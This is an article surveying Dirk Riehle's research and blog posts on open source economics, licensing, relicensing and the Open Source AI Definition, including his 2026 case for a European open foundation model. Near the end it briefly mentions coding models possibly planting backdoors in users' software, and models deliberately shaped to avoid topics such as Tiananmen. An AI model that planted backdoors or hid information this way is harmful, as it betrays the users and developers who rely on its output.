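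Suppose that five companies each spend €1 million a year on the same kind of component, and that no customer chooses a product because of it. If they develop it together for €1 million and spend another €500,000 on coordination, each pays €300,000 and can put the remaining €700,000 into features that customers do notice. This does not work if the component sets one of the companies apart, because that company would be giving away its advantage. Companies may also be tempted to wait for others to pay, since an open source licence lets non-members use the result.

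Foundations seldom write the software themselves. In those that host shared industry platforms, the members supply the developers, and the foundation provides coaching, governance and administration. Riehle and colleagues pointed out this role of the foundation when they recommended a similar body inside companies.

Software vendors lead some foundations, while organisations that merely need the software lead others. Riehle calls the second kind user-led consortia. They had attracted little research when he gave a talk on them in 2014. While preparing it, he found only one academic publication on the Kuali Foundation, through which universities developed administrative software. His group went on to study individual consortia, including openKONSEQUENZ in the energy sector. By 2025 there was enough material for Yenişen Yavuz and Riehle to publish a systematic literature review on why and how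 organisations create such consortia. That year they and Mehrotra also published a study of why companies create vendor-led foundations and how those foundations succeed.

The distinction matters because the members gain different things. A vendor can sell products and services that build on the shared software, whereas a power company can stop depending on a single supplier and influence what the software does. The power company may also have few programmers of its own, in which case the consortium has to pay someone else to write the code.

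### Licences, patterns and data pipelines

*Open Source License Inconsistencies on GitHub* (2023), by Wolter, Barcomb, Riehle and colleagues, examines mismatches between the licence a project declares and the licences of the files it contains. Its material comes from GitHub, the largest platform for hosting open source code. A repository may declare the permissive MIT licence on its front page and still contain files under a copyleft licence that someone copied in years earlier. A company that relies on the declared licence could then ship a closed product without the right to do so.

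Riehle also returned to patterns, this time focusing on research methods. Pattern writers have traditionally relied on their own experience to decide which solutions recur and work. In *Pattern Discovery and Validation Using Scientific Research Methods* (2025), Riehle, Harutyunyan and Barcomb apply established research methods to both finding and checking patterns.

Jayvee, developed in the JValue project, is a programming language for data pipelines, which are programs that fetch data, clean it and store it for later use. A city's table of bus stops, for example, may need new column names and corrected coordinates before anyone can put it on a map. General-purpose languages can also do this, but Jayvee is a domain-specific language, built for this kind of task. In 2025, Heltweg, Schwarz, Riehle and Quast studied how Jayvee affects people's understanding of a pipeline's architecture. A second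 study, published in 2026, used quantitative and qualitative methods to investigate whether such a language makes the structure of a pipeline program easier to understand.

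## The blog and his views on the meaning of open source, including for AI

Riehle uses his blog at dirkriehle.com to announce papers, explain his research to people outside universities and argue with them. Before publishing his 2009 paper on pattern density, he asked the blog's readers about the idea. In early 2026 he posted notices of new articles, advice to journalists on writing about open source, and a forecast for vibe coding, in which non-programmers have an AI write their software.

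Much of the blog is for software vendors and the companies and public agencies that use their products. Riehle notes in *Why an open source requirement (“public money, public code”) is not enough* (2025) that he advises both sides, public agencies as a professor and vendors as a consultant at Bayave. He writes that he views open source "mostly from an economic perspective" and finds it curious when people speak of "donating" a project to the public.

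He also edits the open source column in *Computer*, the magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. The seventh article appeared in April 2020, according to Riehle, and the 26th in December 2023. At that rate, about one every ten weeks, the first would have appeared in 2019. He writes some of the articles himself and invites proposals for the rest. *The Role of Open Source in an AI Arms Race* (Koch, 2025), for instance, looked at open source from the perspective of national defence. Riehle also publishes people who disagree with him. In the 43rd article, Foster and Germonprez criticised vendors that abandon open source licences, and in the 44th, later in 2026, Riehle argued that the outcry over such vendors is counterproductive.

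### Licence and governance

The 26th article was his own *The Future of the Open Source Definition*. Richard Stallman wrote the first definition of free software in 1986. In 1998 the newly founded Open Source Initiative (OSI) listed ten criteria for an open source licence. Anyone can submit a licence to the OSI, whose reviewers compare it with the criteria and add it to a public list if it passes. Riehle calls the definition a significant cultural achievement and values it as a precise way to decide whether a licence is open source.

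The criteria apply only to the licence. They leave out governance, which includes how a project makes decisions and who may contribute. Riehle therefore classifies software projects by both:

| | Open collaboration | Closed governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Open source licence** | Community open source | Vendor-owned open source |
| **Proprietary licence** | Inner source | Closed-source software |

Linux and the Apache web server are community open source. Terraform was vendor-owned open source until HashiCorp changed its licence. A user can't tell the two types apart from the licence alone, but Riehle expects community open source to stay open if people run it well, and vendor-owned open source to become less open over time.

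His reason is the way single-vendor firms earn money. Once the product is mature, the vendor has less need for the goodwill that open source brings, and its investors want their return. Vendors such as MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have switched to source-available licences to keep cloud providers from reselling their programs. These licences make the code public and allow most uses but forbid competing with the vendor. Some of them lift this restriction after two years, when the code becomes available under the permissive Apache licence.

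Riehle called the switch "a foregone conclusion", which has turned out to be too strong. Foster and Germonprez report that Elastic gave up its open source licence in February 2021 but added the AGPL in August 2024, making its search engine open source again. In *The new coming relicensing scare?* (2025), Riehle himself wrote that two strategies were emerging from his interviews on commercial open source. Some firms stay with open source and compete on trademarks, quality and speed, while others use a source-available licence from the start. In the 2023 article he named vendors that had switched but did not count those that had not, so he gave no measure of how common the switch is.

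### Why the definition should stay as it is

Some vendors would like the definition to include source-available licences, because "open source" has a good reputation and governments increasingly ask for it when they buy software. Riehle firmly opposes this. The definition does not allow a licence to discriminate against particular uses or users, as a ban on competing with the vendor does. The same rule excludes "ethical" licences, which forbid uses their authors object to. Riehle points out that rockets and drones run Linux, and that the definition permits this.

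Other people want to make the definition stricter by requiring open governance. Riehle has some sympathy for this view. In *If Open Data is Like Open Source (20 Years Ago) 1/5* (2019), he wrote that the definition had "failed to include" an open collaborative process, so some projects are open source legally but not in spirit. By 2023 he thought such a change unlikely, because companies pay for most open source development and the vendors among them would oppose it. He also thought it would be hard to write a rule that reviewers could apply, although the Apache Software Foundation's written principles might be a start.

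He also expects attempts to weaken the definition to fail, because many other vendors benefit from community open source and would resist. Both forecasts depend on this balance of interests, which has held so far. When the startup GitButler called its source-available code open source in early 2024, Riehle predicted that this attempt would be no more successful than earlier ones.

Riehle proposed a foundation for commercial open source instead of a change to the definition. The foundation would write standards of good behaviour, certify vendors that meet them, and withdraw certificates from those that stop doing so. Certification would give users information about governance that the licence does not contain. But on Riehle's own account, a vendor changes its licence once it can do without the goodwill. By then it can probably do without the certificate too, so the threat of losing it would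 do little to protect users when they most need it. A binding commitment, such as a contract that limits what the vendor may do with outside contributions, would protect them better.

A foundation's backing isn't enough either. Linkerd, a program for managing traffic between services, belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, but all its maintainers worked for one company, Buoyant. In February 2024, Buoyant restricted the ready-to-install stable versions to its customers. The source code stayed open. Later that year, Buoyant said the change had doubled its recurring revenue and made it profitable.

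### Does relicensing damage trust?

Foster and Germonprez write that people who adopt an open source program expect to be able to use, modify and contribute to it indefinitely, and that a vendor breaks this unwritten contract when it changes the terms unilaterally. Users then have to accept the new terms or find another solution, such as a fork, an independent continuation of the last open version. When HashiCorp relicensed Terraform in August 2023, more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto against the decision, but the company did not reverse it. *Why single vendor is the new proprietary* goes further and calls such products "proprietary software in hiding", crediting Riehle with an earlier word for them, "neo-proprietary".

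Riehle argued in 2023 that relicensing does not erode trust in open source, because the definition of open source has never included open governance. He said users could see what kind of company they were dealing with, since it made contributors sign over their rights and had few outside contributors. In his view, anyone who builds on such a product should expect the vendor to demand money eventually. He later added that he would not rely on a chief executive's promise never to relicense, because chief executives leave sooner than investors do.

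He also thinks society gains from these companies even if they relicense. In *Let’s celebrate relicensing from an open source to a proprietary license* (2023), he argued that venture capital funds the work of finding out whether a program can be built and whether anyone wants it. A vendor that relicenses signals that the program can be built and that people want it, and other companies then fork the last open version. OpenTofu, the community fork of Terraform, would not exist without Terraform. In *Stop maligning commercial open source, start helping it* (2024), he stressed that code already released stays open source forever.

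The best-known forks support his argument. OpenTofu, the fork of Terraform, attracted over 30 contributors from more than 10 companies in its first year, although Terraform had few outside contributors. Valkey, the fork of Redis, had over 50 contributors from more than a dozen companies, and over 20 of them had worked on Redis before. But these are widely used programs, and large cloud providers had a commercial reason to support some of the forks. A clinic that depends on a small specialist program can't count on anyone to continue it. His claim that venture capital was necessary is also hard to test, since he grants that a community might have built the same software more slowly.

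By May 2025 he had conceded part of the criticism, writing that relicensing had "created significant distrust" in commercial open source and hurt the business model. This is compatible with his earlier claim, which was about trust in open source generally, but it makes relicensing harder to welcome. He was also more worried about users. An open source licence discourages a vendor from raising prices too far, because customers could fork the program and leave. A source-available licence makes forking much harder, and if the vendor then withdraws its free licence, users who won't pay have to stay on an ageing version. Vendors had assured him that source-available licences attract just as many users as open source ones, so he saw little to stop vendors from adopting them.

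His remedy in 2024 was a new open source licence for the cloud. It would require anyone who sells the licensed program as a service to publish the software used to run that service, which no large cloud provider would want to do. MongoDB had tried this in 2018 with its Server Side Public License, but the OSI did not accept it as open source. Riehle asked the OSI to define a licence that would work, although he believes the existing AGPL already does and that vendors have let themselves be scared away from it. However, no such licence stops a cloud provider from writing a compatible product, such as DocumentDB, Amazon's MongoDB-compatible database service.

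### A European open source AI

In 2026 Riehle applied his distinction between vendor-owned and community software to digital sovereignty, the ability of an organisation or country to control its own computing. *Open source and digital sovereignty* (Riehle, 2026) ranks a customer's options. A closed email service under foreign control offers the least sovereignty and should cost the least. A domestic service built on a single vendor's open source code is safer, because the customer could run the code itself if the price rose. Community software in the customer's own data centre offers the most sovereignty and costs the most. A panel discussion for a German open source competition prompted him to take up the subject and, less directly, to write a post on AI, according to *Quote on digital sovereignty for German Open Source Competition 2026*.

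In *Europe's AI opportunity*, a post published on 24 February 2026, Riehle objected to an article in MIT Technology Review that described Chinese companies as embracing open source AI. He wrote that most of them release only open models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. In his view, open source AI must include every component people need to read, modify, run and distribute the work.

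He sees a danger of "cultural colonialism" in relying on models from other powers. Training data builds a worldview into a model, and that worldview remains when someone downloads the weights. A health model trained mainly on data about people of Chinese descent might give a European patient poor advice. Governments and owners can also shape a model deliberately. His example is Chinese models that avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

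Riehle proposes that European companies jointly build a foundation model, a general model on which others base their products, and release all of it. The companies might earn nothing from the model itself, but they could earn money from products around it and would reduce what American and Chinese companies can charge. He compares this to Intel's support for Linux against Windows. The experience would also stay in Europe as engineers moved between local employers.

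He wants the EU to regulate AI but not to fund this work, because he expects subsidies to attract companies that want the money but deliver nothing useful. As in other open source consortia, companies may wait for others to pay, and a competitive foundation model costs much more than the software they usually share. Two European consortia listed in a 2025 webinar at the University of Cologne are not evidence that companies would pay on their own. One is supported by the European Commission. The other is Swiss, includes the universities ETH and EPFL, and had by then released models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

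### Wikipedia as a test of bias

Riehle suggests that the EU could require a test or certificate for AI used in products, and he would use Wikipedia as the ground truth. Its editors argue over disputed points in public until they settle them. A tester could ask a model about several hundred such points and compare its answers with the articles. If the two conflict, he writes, "we can safely assume" that someone has tampered with the model for ulterior motives.

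That conclusion does not follow, because a model may differ from Wikipedia by mistake or because its training data was unbalanced. Bias can arise without an ulterior motive, as in Riehle's own example of soap dispensers that worked only for white hands. A model can also pass the test and still be biased. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so a model may repeat an article correctly but show bias when drafting a policy or assessing a job applicant.

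Wikipedia also changes over time, and its language editions, written by separate communities, can differ on the same event. On contested questions, editors often report several positions without choosing one. If companies needed to match Wikipedia to sell their products in Europe, they would have a reason to edit it. A fixed, dated selection of articles would help guard against such edits, and the test could then catch plain omissions, such as that of Tiananmen. The test is much less suited to values. Riehle does not seem to have decided which values he means, since he asks for a test of a superpower's "political values" in one version of the post and its "cultural values" in another.

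### Training data and the Open Source AI Definition

The OSI had released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. Riehle's February 2026 post, the only one on his blog tagged "Open Source AI", does not mention the definition. His appeal to the OSI on 5 November 2024, eight days after the release, was for the cloud licence. Neither the post nor the appeal shows whether he supports or opposes the definition.

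The definition requires developers to release the model's weights and the code they used to prepare the data and train the model. What they must do with the training data depends on its legal status, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*:

| Training data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
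| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Disclose in full where to find it |
| Obtainable, possibly for a fee | Disclose in full where to get it |
| Unshareable, such as patient records | Describe it in detail |

For example, a hospital could not download the patient records behind a medical model, but it should learn enough about them to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients.

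The OSI's main reason for not requiring the full dataset is copyright. Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who works for the code platform GitHub, explained this for the OSI in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. EU law allows developers to copy copyrighted works for text and data mining, which includes AI training, but not to republish them. For example, if a website reserves all rights to its articles but has not opted out of mining, a company may train on the articles but may not publish them in a dataset. If open source AI required publishing the full dataset, its developers could not use articles that their proprietary competitors use legally.

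Critics reply that the OSI has given up too much. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, Schneier (2024) argues that the training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The OSI answers that developers can modify a trained model without its original data. Red Hat, which sells open source software to companies, asks for less than the OSI and would accept openly licensed weights combined with open source software components.

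Riehle writes that his proposed European consortium could use only open data and would start at a disadvantage to companies that buy personal data, so he wants a permissive licence that lets members add private data in their own closed products. Under the OSI's definition, however, the consortium could also train on protected web pages whose owners have not opted out, as long as it disclosed where it got them.

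Riehle's worry about hidden worldviews is a good reason to accept the handicap. People can adapt a model without its training data, but they need the data to investigate where a bias came from, and a description of the data gives them less to work with. Training a model entirely on open datasets is possible. The research institute AI2 is developing its OLMo models this way, as the OSI noted in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). However, the permissive licence would undo some of the benefit, because a member could train the model further on private data and change the worldview built into it, and its customers would be unable to inspect how.

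### Adoption and shared development

Riehle argues in the post that open models cannot do for AI what open source did for software. Open source alternatives hold down the prices of established vendors, reach customers with smaller budgets and create a market around themselves. He says this "won't work" when only the weights are released, because no commercial community will form to continue developing the model.

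The use of open models is growing. In *Open Enables a Lot* (2026), the OSI links the success of open-weight and open source AI to growing adoption, lower costs, narrowing performance gaps and a desire for more control. Riehle writes that many are "only too eager" to use a cheap Chinese alternative to American models, and that cheap does not mean inferior. So open weights are enough to give customers a cheaper alternative, even without a community to develop the model. Riehle also finds it believable that Chinese coding models could introduce backdoors into the software people write with them.

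A company that adapts a Chinese model to its customer service improves the model for itself, but the original developer's next release need not include that work. In open source software, the company could submit its change, and other users would receive it with the next version. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, agrees with Riehle that open weights do not allow people to build a community in the same way. Growing adoption does not contradict their claim, because it shows that more people use the models, not that more people help develop them. Testing the claim would require finding out how much of each new release came from outside the company that owns the model.

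Riehle's research on single-vendor firms suggests that a model's owner may not mind a lack of outside contributions. Those firms succeed even though their users contribute almost no code, and a Chinese company that releases weights can likewise gain influence and customers while doing all the development itself. Users bear the risk that the company will stop releasing new weights. They could keep the last version and train it further, but they could not rebuild it from scratch without the original data and training code.
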